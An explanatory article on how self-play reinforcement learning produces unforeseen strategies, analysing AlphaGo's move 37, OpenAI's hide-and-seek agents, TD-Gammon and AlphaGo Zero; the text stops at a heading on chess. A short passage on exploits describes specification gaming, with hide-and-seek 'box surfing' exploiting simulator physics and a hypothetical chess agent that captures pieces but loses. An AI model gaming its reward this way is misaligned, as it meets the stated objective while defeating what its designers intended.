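# Unforeseen strategies in self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning: AlphaGo's move 37, hide-and-seek tool use, and the line between creativity and exploit

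## What is an unforeseen strategy, and how can training produce one?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule then adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs for board games, video games and simulated worlds, often by letting a program play against copies of itself. Some of these programs have arrived at unforeseen strategies, which their designers neither wrote into them nor expected. Two standard examples are AlphaGo's move 37 and the use of tools in simulated hide-and-seek.

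In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles in Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a play that commentators took for a mistake. It won that game, and won the match four games to one. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* describes the move as "pivotal and creative".

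Three years later, a team at OpenAI trained simulated players of hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that after some 380 million games, the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, which the team called "box surfing". This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and any box they were gripping moved with them.

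Go players came to admire AlphaGo's move 37, while box surfing in hide-and-seek looks more like a loophole. Both came from the same kind of training, and how that training works explains why it can produce either.

### From reward to strategy

The *agent* is the program that acts and learns. Its *environment* is everything it acts in, such as the rules of Go and the opponent, or a simulated arena and its physics. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, takes an action, and then receives a *reward*, which is a single number. It chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training runs in *episodes*, such as one game of Go or one round of hide-and-seek. The *return* following an action is the sum of the rewards from that action to the end of the episode.

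In most current work the policy is a neural network, and changing the network's numerical parameters changes the probabilities. Many training methods build on one update, applied to every action the agent took in an episode:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s, θ) for the probability of action a in state s, G for the return that followed the action, and α for a small number that sets the step size. The last factor, ∇ ln π, is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. This policy-gradient update makes the actions that led up to a positive return more likely, in proportion to the return, and makes those that led up to a negative return less likely. Practical versions usually subtract from G an estimate of the expected return in that state, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. Baker and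 colleagues used a refinement of this sort called Proximal Policy Optimization.

A toy case shows what the update responds to. Give the agent two actions, a usual one and a rare one, and let p be the probability of the rare one. Give each action an adjustable score, and let the policy turn the scores into probabilities in the standard way (by exponentiating them and dividing by the total). The average push on the rare action's score then works out as

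α · p(1 − p) · (average return of the rare action − average return of the usual one).

The sign of the push depends only on the difference in return. The designers' intentions don't affect it, so an action they would never have thought of can become more likely as readily as one they hoped for, provided it scores better. The size of the push depends on p. At p = 0.01 it is about a twenty-fifth of what it would be at p = 0.5, and at p = 0 it vanishes, so the agent has to try the rare action by chance before training can favour it.

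Designers use the reward to define success and deliberately leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. The natural reward in chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. If a designer added points for capturing pieces, the agent might learn to capture pieces and lose games. The hide-and-seek team followed the same principle. On each step after an opening preparation phase, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so the agents received nothing for touching a box.

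Leaving the "how" open allows surprising strategies, but it also makes them hard to find. A useful strategy is often a long chain of actions, and an untrained agent is very unlikely to produce the chain by accident. If a strategy needs ten particular actions in a row and the policy gives each a probability of one in a hundred, the whole chain comes up on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. The update can strengthen a chain only after it has occurred. Box surfing is such a chain, in which the seekers bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box, take hold of it and push. Something must have led them towards it in stages.

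### Opponents that keep changing the task

Training can produce unforeseen strategies in good part because of the opponents an agent faces. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several learning agents share an environment as rivals, teammates or both, so each is part of the problem the others face. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play*, a form of this training, by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s and became the first backgammon program to compete with human experts.

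*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-player version of Go to explain what an opponent adds. The player tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion and the simple solution fails. The grid is the same, but the game is now one that people have studied for millennia.

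The second player matters so much because it learns too. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent always plays rock, training will find the policy of always playing paper, which scores +1 a game. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the same policy, with its parameters unchanged, scores −1. The learner's task has changed even though the rules have not. Graepel (2020) makes the same point in *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saying that the evolving behaviour of the other learners poses ever new tasks.

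Leibo and three colleagues, all then at DeepMind, call a change of this kind a *challenge*, which they define as a change in a policy's value relative to other policies. Teachers and engineers have long arranged challenges into a curriculum, an order that helps the learner. When the learners produce the sequence themselves, each by adapting to the others, the researchers call it an *autocurriculum*. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because the opponent is about as strong as the learner. A learner that won or lost every game would have little to learn from. The agent's copy can also learn to take advantage of any weakness the agent has, which pressures the agent to fix it.

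This matters for learning long chains of actions, because training often gets stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do better. A new challenge from an opponent can get training moving again. A ramp is of little use to a seeker while the hiders run about in the open, but it becomes valuable once they sit behind walls. The seeker's old behavior then earns less reward, so ordinary training updates push it toward something new without a separate search for novelty. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The phrase refers to the field's standard distinction between exploring (trying actions of unknown worth) and exploiting (taking the actions that have earned the most reward so far), not to exploits in the sense of loopholes.

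The paper calls itself a manifesto, and it bases its argument on evolutionary biology and game programs that already existed. It also acknowledges that an autocurriculum may lead nowhere. In rock-paper-scissors, learners can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever without getting any better. Forgetting can produce the same cycle in richer games, because an old strategy can win again if the newest version of an agent has lost the answer to it. The usual remedy is to train against many varied past versions as well as the latest one. For games as large as chess and Go, the paper says only that self-play "really does seem" able to keep producing innovations, which is an observation about particular games and not a proven result.

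### Unforeseen by whom?

A strategy can be unforeseen by an agent's designers, by human experts at the game, or by everyone who has written about it. Suppose an engineer who knows little about chess beyond the rules trains a program by self-play, and the program starts giving up a pawn in the opening to bring its pieces out faster. This surprises the engineer, but any club player would recognize it as a gambit. If today's grandmasters all dismiss this particular gambit but a forgotten nineteenth-century manual recommends it, the strategy surprises the experts too, though it still isn't new. It is new only if no book or recorded game contains it, and even then someone may have thought of it without writing it down.

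Real cases vary in the same way. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences in Go. Nobody had programmed them in, but they would not have surprised a professional. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, a program did surprise players. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that people tend to avoid moving the king to the middle of the board, and that the program beat human competitors by doing just that.

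OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had no experts and no literature, so only its designers were in a position to be surprised by the agents' strategies. The training went through six stages. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four did not surprise the team, who had predicted running, chasing and the building of forts. Baker and colleagues write that they expected the fourth stage to be the last, and that the two further strategies, box surfing and the defence against it, surprised them. A strategy that nobody programmed can therefore still be foreseen, and the word "emergent", common in this research, covers both foreseen and unforeseen strategies.

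Here, an unforeseen strategy is one that the system's designers neither programmed nor expected. Whether human experts also failed to expect it is a separate question, and the more interesting one for AlphaGo's move 37. The designers' surprise is somewhat weak evidence that a strategy was unforeseen, because they usually report it afterwards and it depends on how hard they had thought about what might happen. Surprise, whether the designers' or the experts', is also little guide to how good the strategy is.

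### Why an unforeseen strategy may score well

A high return is some evidence of quality, since training would have dropped a strategy that kept losing to the alternatives. But a strategy can earn a high return for different reasons.

An unforeseen strategy may be *sound*, meaning that it would hold up against the best possible replies in the game as its designers meant it. In rock-paper-scissors, the sound strategy can be calculated exactly. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, and no other policy can guarantee as much. Nobody can do this calculation for Go, which has 10 to the power of 170 possible board configurations according to Google DeepMind, so judgments of soundness rest on analysis by strong players and stronger programs.

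A strategy can also score well by using a flaw in the environment or the reward that the designers would want to fix if they knew about it. Such a strategy is an *exploit*. The chess agent that collects pieces but loses games exploits a flaw in the reward. This is also *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated objective literally without achieving the outcome it was meant to produce. Box surfing relied on an oddity in the simulated physics, but the reward worked as intended because the seekers did find the hiders.

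A strategy may work only against the opponents that the agent met in training. Suppose those opponents play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the agent does best by always playing paper, which averages a quarter of a point per game. But a new opponent that notices this can play scissors and win every game. Self-play always carries this risk because the opponents all descend from the same program and may overlook the same weaknesses. If no copy exploits a weakness, the agent never loses because of it, so the training updates don't correct it.

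The return G is a single number that doesn't identify which of these sources led to success. A strategy can also depend on more than one of them. Box surfing needed both the simulator's peculiar physics and hiders who left their boxes unlocked. After enough further games, the hiders learned to lock them.

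## How did AlphaGo come to play move 37, and how good was the move?

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it, which requires filling every empty point next to the stone and any stones connected to it. Black moves first, so White received 7.5 extra points in the Seoul match to compensate.

A major decision in the opening is how far from the edge to play. Players count lines inward from the edge, so a stone on the third line has two empty points between it and the side of the board. Securing territory with a row on the third line takes few stones, because the edge already closes off one side. A row on the fourth line holds the area between it and the edge less firmly but has more influence over the centre, which helps in later fights. Traditional teaching recommends these two lines for most opening moves.

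A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the attacker plays on the fourth. If the defender pushes along underneath, each new stone secures two points of territory, and the attacker gets a wall facing the centre in return. Against a stone on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth, and each of the defender's pushes secures three points, which professionals thought was too much to give away.

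AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit of this second kind. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed its stone at P10, halfway up the board on the fifth line from the right edge, against a white stone on the fourth line.

### The second game in Seoul

Lee had studied the five games in which AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and he predicted that he would win the match 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. He lost the first game. The second took place the next day, 10 March 2016.

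When AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, one of the match commentators said "I think we're seeing an original move" and checked his screens for a mistake, according to the Barbican Centre, a London arts centre that held an exhibition about AI in 2019. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because it looked so wrong. Fan Hui called the move strange but beautiful, according to Haikara's interview with Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before he replied, according to the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017). That was an eighth of the two hours he had before short time limits set in.

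He had two natural replies, at the two points adjacent to both stones. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a post on a University at Buffalo web page, he chose P11, to defend the upper side, over Q10, which would have pushed along the fourth line. In the closing phase, AlphaGo forced him back two rows, to the second line, along the lower half of the right side.

The move also gave a purpose to some of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves. At move 13 AlphaGo had left the bottom of the board, where professionals would have extended first. At move 15 it had played a *peep*, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, which players usually save for much later. Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, on the day of the game, that AlphaGo reinforced this area at move 29 and then made "the whole thing work" with the shoulder hit. It ended up with 10 points of territory there.

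Lee resigned after 211 moves, a few points behind. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) attributes the loss to some middle-game play in the centre, where AlphaGo outclassed him. It also quotes Lee as saying that he never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game". DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was more guarded. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he was pleased AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful moves "according to the commentators". AlphaGo's developers could not judge the move themselves and relied on professionals, who had at first thought it was an error.

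Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### What AlphaGo learned from people and what from itself

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee first learned from human games, and those games still strongly influenced its choice of moves. Popular accounts often say that AlphaGo taught itself Go from nothing, a description that fits the later AlphaGo Zero. In the Barbican's exhibition text, for example, Hassabis says that the final version learns the game from scratch, and Fan Hui attributes move 37 to AlphaGo's freedom from the tradition and teaching of human play.

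*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the three-stage training of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

The first produced a *policy network*, a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. The team trained it to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server. The players were strong, ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server, but the games were not a collection of professional tournament games. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had played. This is the policy-gradient update with the return fixed at 1 and the human's move in place of the agent's own. The best network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time on positions it had not trained on, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. AlphaGo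 used a somewhat smaller and faster network, with an accuracy of 55.4%. The team also trained a much cruder policy that predicted the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

In the second stage, the team copied the human-trained policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to the latest one. The only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move and the network didn't look ahead. The best earlier networks trained only on human moves had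 won 11% of their games against Pachi.

The third stage produced a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value v corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + v)/2. The team first trained it on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge new positions. The team then generated 30 million new games and took one position from each.

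The way DeepMind generated the value network's training games matters for unusual moves. The human-trained network played each game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then picked one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game. The training example was the position just after the random move, paired with the game's final result. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions that followed random moves, many of them moves no human would have considered, and from how those games ended under strong play. Most of the random moves must have been terrible, but a network that had seen only human choices would have had much less basis for judging a stone on an unfamiliar point.

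The program that faced Lee five months later was stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the differences in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero. Its policy and value networks were larger and trained for longer. It ran on 48 of Google's own machine-learning chips instead of 176 graphics processors, which let it evaluate positions faster. Most importantly, its value network learned from fast games that the whole of AlphaGo, including its lookahead search, played against itself, whereas the earlier version's had learned from games between policy networks alone. The team repeated this several times, using each improved value network to play better games, which then trained the next one. In the paper's ratings, the Lee version scores 3,739 and the Fan version 3,144, a gap that implies the newer program would win about 97% of games between them.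 The paper describes the Lee version as similar to the published one in most other regards, so the published search is the best available guide to how it chose its moves, though the two programs differed slightly.

### How the search picks a move

Before each move, AlphaGo looked ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts at the current position and branches for each legal move, then for each reply, and so on. The program runs many simulations, each with four steps.

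First, AlphaGo follows the tree down from the current position, choosing each move by a formula given below. When it reaches the end of the part of the tree built so far, it may add the new position to the tree, and the policy network then gives each legal move from there a probability, called its *prior*. Next, it evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and the fast, crude policy plays the game out for both sides to a win or a loss. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight. Finally, it uses this average to update the running average for each branch it followed.

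At the end of each search, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often. Silver and colleagues chose this over the move with the highest average value because a high average can come from a few lucky simulations. If the two moves differed, AlphaGo kept searching.

The formula for choosing a branch gives every move a score and takes the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, on the same scale from −1 to +1. P(a) is the prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number of those that chose move a, and c is a constant that the team set to 5.

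The second term is a bonus for exploring a move. It's large when the move has a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase, until the score depends almost entirely on Q. The search therefore starts by favoring moves the policy network rates highly, then shifts toward those that have done well in earlier simulations.

The factor √N matters a great deal for a move with a tiny prior. An untried move's n stays at zero, so its bonus keeps growing as N grows. Any move with a prior above zero will therefore be tried if the search runs long enough, and the formula determines how long that takes. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* raises the worry that the program might never have tried the move, and finds no guarantee in the paper that every legal move gets at least one evaluation. There is indeed no such guarantee for a search with a time limit.

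The priors came from the network trained on human moves, although the version improved by self-play beat it in more than 80% of games. The researchers tried both networks in the search, and the human-trained one gave the stronger program. They suggest that people spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. A search benefits from varied candidates because it can check them itself. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the stronger self-play policy.

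When AlphaGo chose its 37th move, a model of how humans usually play guided which moves it considered, and results from self-play strongly influenced how it rated them.

### One in ten thousand

The best-known figure about move 37 is its one in ten thousand chance. Google DeepMind describes this as the chance "of being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself was very unlikely to play the move. In the Barbican's text, Fan Hui says more precisely that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a *player* selecting it. This fits the policy network trained on human games, which estimates what a strong player on the KGS server would do in that position.

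The figure is a neural network's estimate for a very rare event rather than a count from similar positions, and such estimates are hard to check. The 57% accuracy measures how often the network's top-ranked move was right, but doesn't show whether moves it rated at 0.0001 really occurred once in ten thousand times. The figure's rough size is still informative. After 36 moves at least 325 points on the board were empty, so a random choice among them would have landed on P10 about once in 325 tries. The network rated the move some thirty times less likely than that. It had learned that strong players avoid such a move, as the commentators' reactions also suggested.

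The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was. Most moves that a strong player would make only once in ten thousand times are blunders. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for move 78, with which Lee won the fourth game, so by the network's estimate Lee's move was as unlikely as AlphaGo's move 37.

### How a move with a tiny prior can win the search

A calculation for an invented position, using the published formula and constant, illustrates how the search can overcome such a prior.

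Suppose the leading move has a prior of 0.3 and an average result of 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning. A rare move has a prior of 0.0001, and its average starts at 0 because no simulation has tried it. For simplicity, suppose all the simulations so far have gone to the leading move.

After N simulations, the leading move's score is close to 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 / √N, and the rare move's score is 5 × 0.0001 × √N. These scores are 0.25 and 0.005 after 100 simulations, and 0.115 and 0.05 after 10,000. The scores are equal when √N is about 214, so the search first tries the rare move after roughly 46,000 simulations.

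If the rare move then turns out to be worth 0.15 (a 57.5% chance of winning), its score stays above the leading move's even after its bonus has faded. The simulations then go to the rare move, and after about 46,000 more it has more visits than the leading move, so AlphaGo plays it. If it had turned out to be worth 0.05, the search would have gone straight back to the leading move.

Numbers of this size were well within AlphaGo's means. A single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second from an empty board, so 48 threads at that speed would get through 46,000 in about a second. But the figure of 46,000 itself depends heavily on the assumptions:

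| Change to the example | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| None | about 46,000 |
| Rare move's prior is 0.001 | 900 |
| Rare move's prior is 0.00001 | about 4 million |
| Leading move averages 0.20 | about 166,000 |
| Leading move averages −0.05 | about 580 |

The last row is so low because an untried move starts with a value of 0, which stands for an even game. When the favourite looks worse than even, almost any untried move looks better, and the search quickly spreads to other moves.

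Several details of the real search would also change the number. One is that AlphaGo adjusted the policy network's probabilities with a setting that the paper calls a softmax temperature, at 0.67. The paper writes this as an exponent on the probabilities. Read that way, it flattens them, so a move at 0.0001 might end up with a prior nearer 0.001. In the more common meaning of the term, a temperature below 1 makes unlikely moves even less likely. In the table, the first reading makes the wait about fifty times shorter, while the second could make it a hundred times longer.

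The program also kept the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next and continued searching while Lee was thinking, so part of the search was already done when its turn came. It ran many simulations at once, and while one was under way it temporarily counted that branch as having lost three games, which made the others more likely to try different moves. In a real position, the search divides its visits among dozens of moves, not two.

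A single unlucky game can also make the search miss a good move with a very low prior, so the same program in the same position might not choose that move every time. In the example, the rare move is worth 0.15 on average, but the first simulation through it provides only one estimate from the value network and the result of one game played to the end. If that game is lost, the move's average after one try is half of 0.15 plus half of −1, or −0.425. The search would then drop the move, and the bonus would need about 4.4 million simulations to bring it back, compared with about 45,000 if the prior were 0.001.

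*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reaches a similar view about training. Two copies of AlphaGo trained separately would have played different games against themselves, and one of them might never have met the kind of position that showed such a move to be good. The post also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the quick policy that played games to the end had learned only from human moves. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow, because the quick policy only had to play on for both sides after the shoulder hit was on the board. If Black won most of those games, the average would rise. DeepMind's paper shows that both sources of evaluation contributed a good deal. In its tests, a version with both had a rating of 2,890, compared with 2,416 using only the played-out games and 2,177 using only the value network. The policy network without any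 search reached 1,517. Without the search's values and visit counts for move 37, nobody can say how much the value network and the played-out games each contributed to choosing it.

### What stronger programs make of it

In 2016 hardly anyone could check the move against a better player. People can now use KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play and is stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played another exchange (a move and its reply) first, and then the same shoulder hit.

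KataGo's main developer, who is also an experienced amateur player, analyzed the move in an online discussion some years later. Before any search, a recent version of KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25%. Both players had other options that were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves that follow.

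AlphaGo's figure of one in ten thousand and KataGo's of one in four are estimates of different things. AlphaGo's prior estimated how likely a strong human was to play the move. KataGo's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns to predict the outcome of the program's own searches, so its prior estimates how likely a very strong program would be to choose the move after looking ahead. Both estimates can be right, because a move can be rare among people and common among programs. The difference strongly affects how soon the search tries a move. In the example above, a rival move with a prior of 0.25 would first be tried on the second simulation.

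KataGo's developer thinks the difficulty of finding move 37 lay in judging the position rather than in calculation. The position contains no sharp tactics for the move to solve, and a good player can see the likely continuations and the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Today's networks often judge this well before any search, and the search then catches the cases where that judgment runs into a tactical problem. AlphaGo's initial judgment came from a model of human players, who disliked the move, so it had to rely more on search.

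DeepMind's accounts give the move a much larger role in the result. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal and says it helped win the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that it "proved to be decisive" and that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

The flat evaluation is weak evidence against this by itself, because a strong program's estimate for a position already accounts for good play by the player to move. The estimate stays level after a good move and falls only after a mistake, so a brilliant move already factored into it would leave it as flat as a routine one would. The stronger evidence is KataGo's assessment that other moves would have given AlphaGo much the same chances. Hassabis's point about the stone's later usefulness doesn't answer this, because a different move would have led to a different game,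 with its own stones in useful places.

Judgments from the time disagree on who was ahead after move 37, and none comes from a player as strong as today's programs. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* concludes that in analytical terms the move did not win the game, and it cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee himself felt that he never led, and AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the later part of the game. After the game, a poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion among Go players, relayed the view of Myungwan Kim, a top professional, that Lee had made no mistakes up to about move 150, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top. KataGo accepts Lee's reply to move 37, which suggests that he lost because of something later in the game.

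The move may have hurt Lee in another way. The Buffalo post describes it as a blow in human terms and compares Lee to Garry Kasparov, who by its estimate played 200 rating points below his usual level against the chess computer Deep Blue. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. By the last quarter of the game he had only one minute a move, and he seemed to stumble for lack of time. A surprising move can use up a player's time and unsettle them whether or not it is better than the alternatives. How much move 37 affected Lee's play can't be measured, because the game can't be replayed without it.

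KataGo's evaluation has limits too, because KataGo also learned by self-play, and two programs trained in similar ways may make the same mistake. Still, two versions of KataGo years apart both rated the move favorably, and neither learned from human games that could have biased it toward AlphaGo's choice. On present evidence, move 37 was sound, but it was one of several good moves available and was not the move that won the game.

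DeepMind had built human preferences into the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, and those preferences nearly ruled out move 37. But AlphaGo had also learned to judge positions from the results of games against itself, and its search allowed that judgment to override the human preferences. Professionals thought the move was a mistake, but analysis by stronger programs has since supported AlphaGo's choice. KataGo's developer considers this similar in kind to the best human play. A top professional may also find a move that suits one particular position and that most strong amateurs would never consider, and would have just as much trouble explaining it.

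## What else has self-play found in board games, and could people learn it?

Backgammon players began learning from a self-taught program more than twenty years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Two players roll two dice to move their checkers around a track in opposite directions, and the first to bring them all home and then off the board wins. A player can hit an opposing checker that stands alone and send it back to the start, but two or more checkers together are safe and block the way. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself.

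Given a position, TD-Gammon's network estimates the chances of four outcomes, a normal win or a double-value win for either side. The program scores every position it can reach with its roll and moves to the best one. During training, it adjusted each estimate towards the one that followed it in the same game:

Δw = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k)

Here w stands for the network's weights and Y(t) for its estimate at move t, while α and ∇ mean the same as in the policy-gradient update. The sum runs over every position k up to that point in the game. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% from one move to the next, the rule raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for earlier positions. After the last move, the real result replaces the next estimate, so the estimates ultimately depend on who won.

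The networks started with random weights, and their first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. After 200,000 games, the best network given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from expert games. For the stronger versions of TD-Gammon, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, so those versions used expert concepts, though they never copied human moves. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

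TD-Gammon played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 differently from experts. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a lone checker onto a valuable point and hoping the opponent doesn't hit it before a second checker arrives. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to "split" the two rearmost checkers by moving one of them forward a step. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split, and some did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

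Robertie's article used a *rollout*, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the results. This is somewhat circular, because the program that rated the split higher also played both sides of the games used to confirm it. The tournament results were separate evidence, although a few wins in a dice game don't prove much. Tesauro's better defence is that experts had found rollouts reliable for most ordinary positions, even when the program playing them was only of intermediate strength.

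His more complicated example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and used half of it to build a block near his home. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have used that half to advance two rear checkers together, to a point on the board that players considered poor for defence. In its rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point per game better, which is a lot in backgammon, and many experts raised their opinion of that defensive point. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought TD-Gammon's advantage over people lay in vague positions where judgment matters more than calculation. KataGo's developer attributed the difficulty of AlphaGo's move 37 to the same kind of judgment.

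### Go without human games

The dice helped TD-Gammon by taking it into positions it wouldn't have chosen. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that worked only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

DeepMind therefore added randomness when it built two successors to AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random play, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. In both, a single network supplies the priors and the estimate of who will win. The program searches before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its priors match the moves selected by the search and its estimates match the game results.

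According to McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move in its chess training. It mixed random noise into the priors, so the search sometimes seriously explored moves that the network rated very low. For the first 30 moves of a game, counting both players' moves, it also chose at random, favouring the moves the search had visited most, instead of always playing the top one.

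AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. Besides the corner sequences mentioned earlier, DeepMind's paper lists standard openings, capturing races and life-and-death problems among the things it learned on its own. It sometimes learned them in an odd order. A *ladder* is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it runs diagonally across the board. Beginners learn it in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training. It also played some corner sequences that people use, then dropped them for variations that players hadn't known.

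The result was much stronger than anything trained on human games. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, and quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Human Go players were slowly moving towards the choices of self-play programs long before any such program existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games and compared the moves with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose over the centuries, then climbed steeply from 2017, when people could study the program's moves directly.

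### The early 3-3 invasion

Go players had long known the 3-3 invasion and thought they understood when it was bad. A common opening move is to place a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. This stone influences the surrounding area but leaves room underneath, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally below it, and live in the corner. In return, the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Textbooks advised against invading early in the game, because such a wall can be useful almost everywhere when the board is nearly empty.

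AlphaGo invaded early anyway, but Baker and Fan explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017) that it left out the last four stones of the textbook sequence. In those moves, the invader bends around the wall on the second line, the defender blocks, the invader connects, and the defender adds a stone to protect the wall. They make the corner safe but also repair the wall. Without them, the corner is slightly less secure, although the invader can still finish the sequence later or escape along the side. The invader keeps the territory, and the defender's wall is worth less than in the textbook sequence.

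Other moves by AlphaGo suggest that it generally valued walls less than human players do. In the Magic Sword, a famously complicated corner sequence, it often took territory while letting its opponent build a powerful wall, then played as if the wall might become a target. In another game, it placed six stones along the second line, which according to a Go proverb leads only to defeat. The six stones secured just four points of territory, but they kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo then reduced White's influence from both ends.

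Baker and Fan wrote for DeepMind, which had an interest in AlphaGo's reputation, and they give no winning percentages for these moves. Professionals took the moves seriously. By April 2017 at least one had tried the early invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had won a tournament game with the Magic Sword variation. This version of AlphaGo, too, had first learned from human games, and it still usually followed human corner sequences.

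### Sacrifices and rook's pawns in chess

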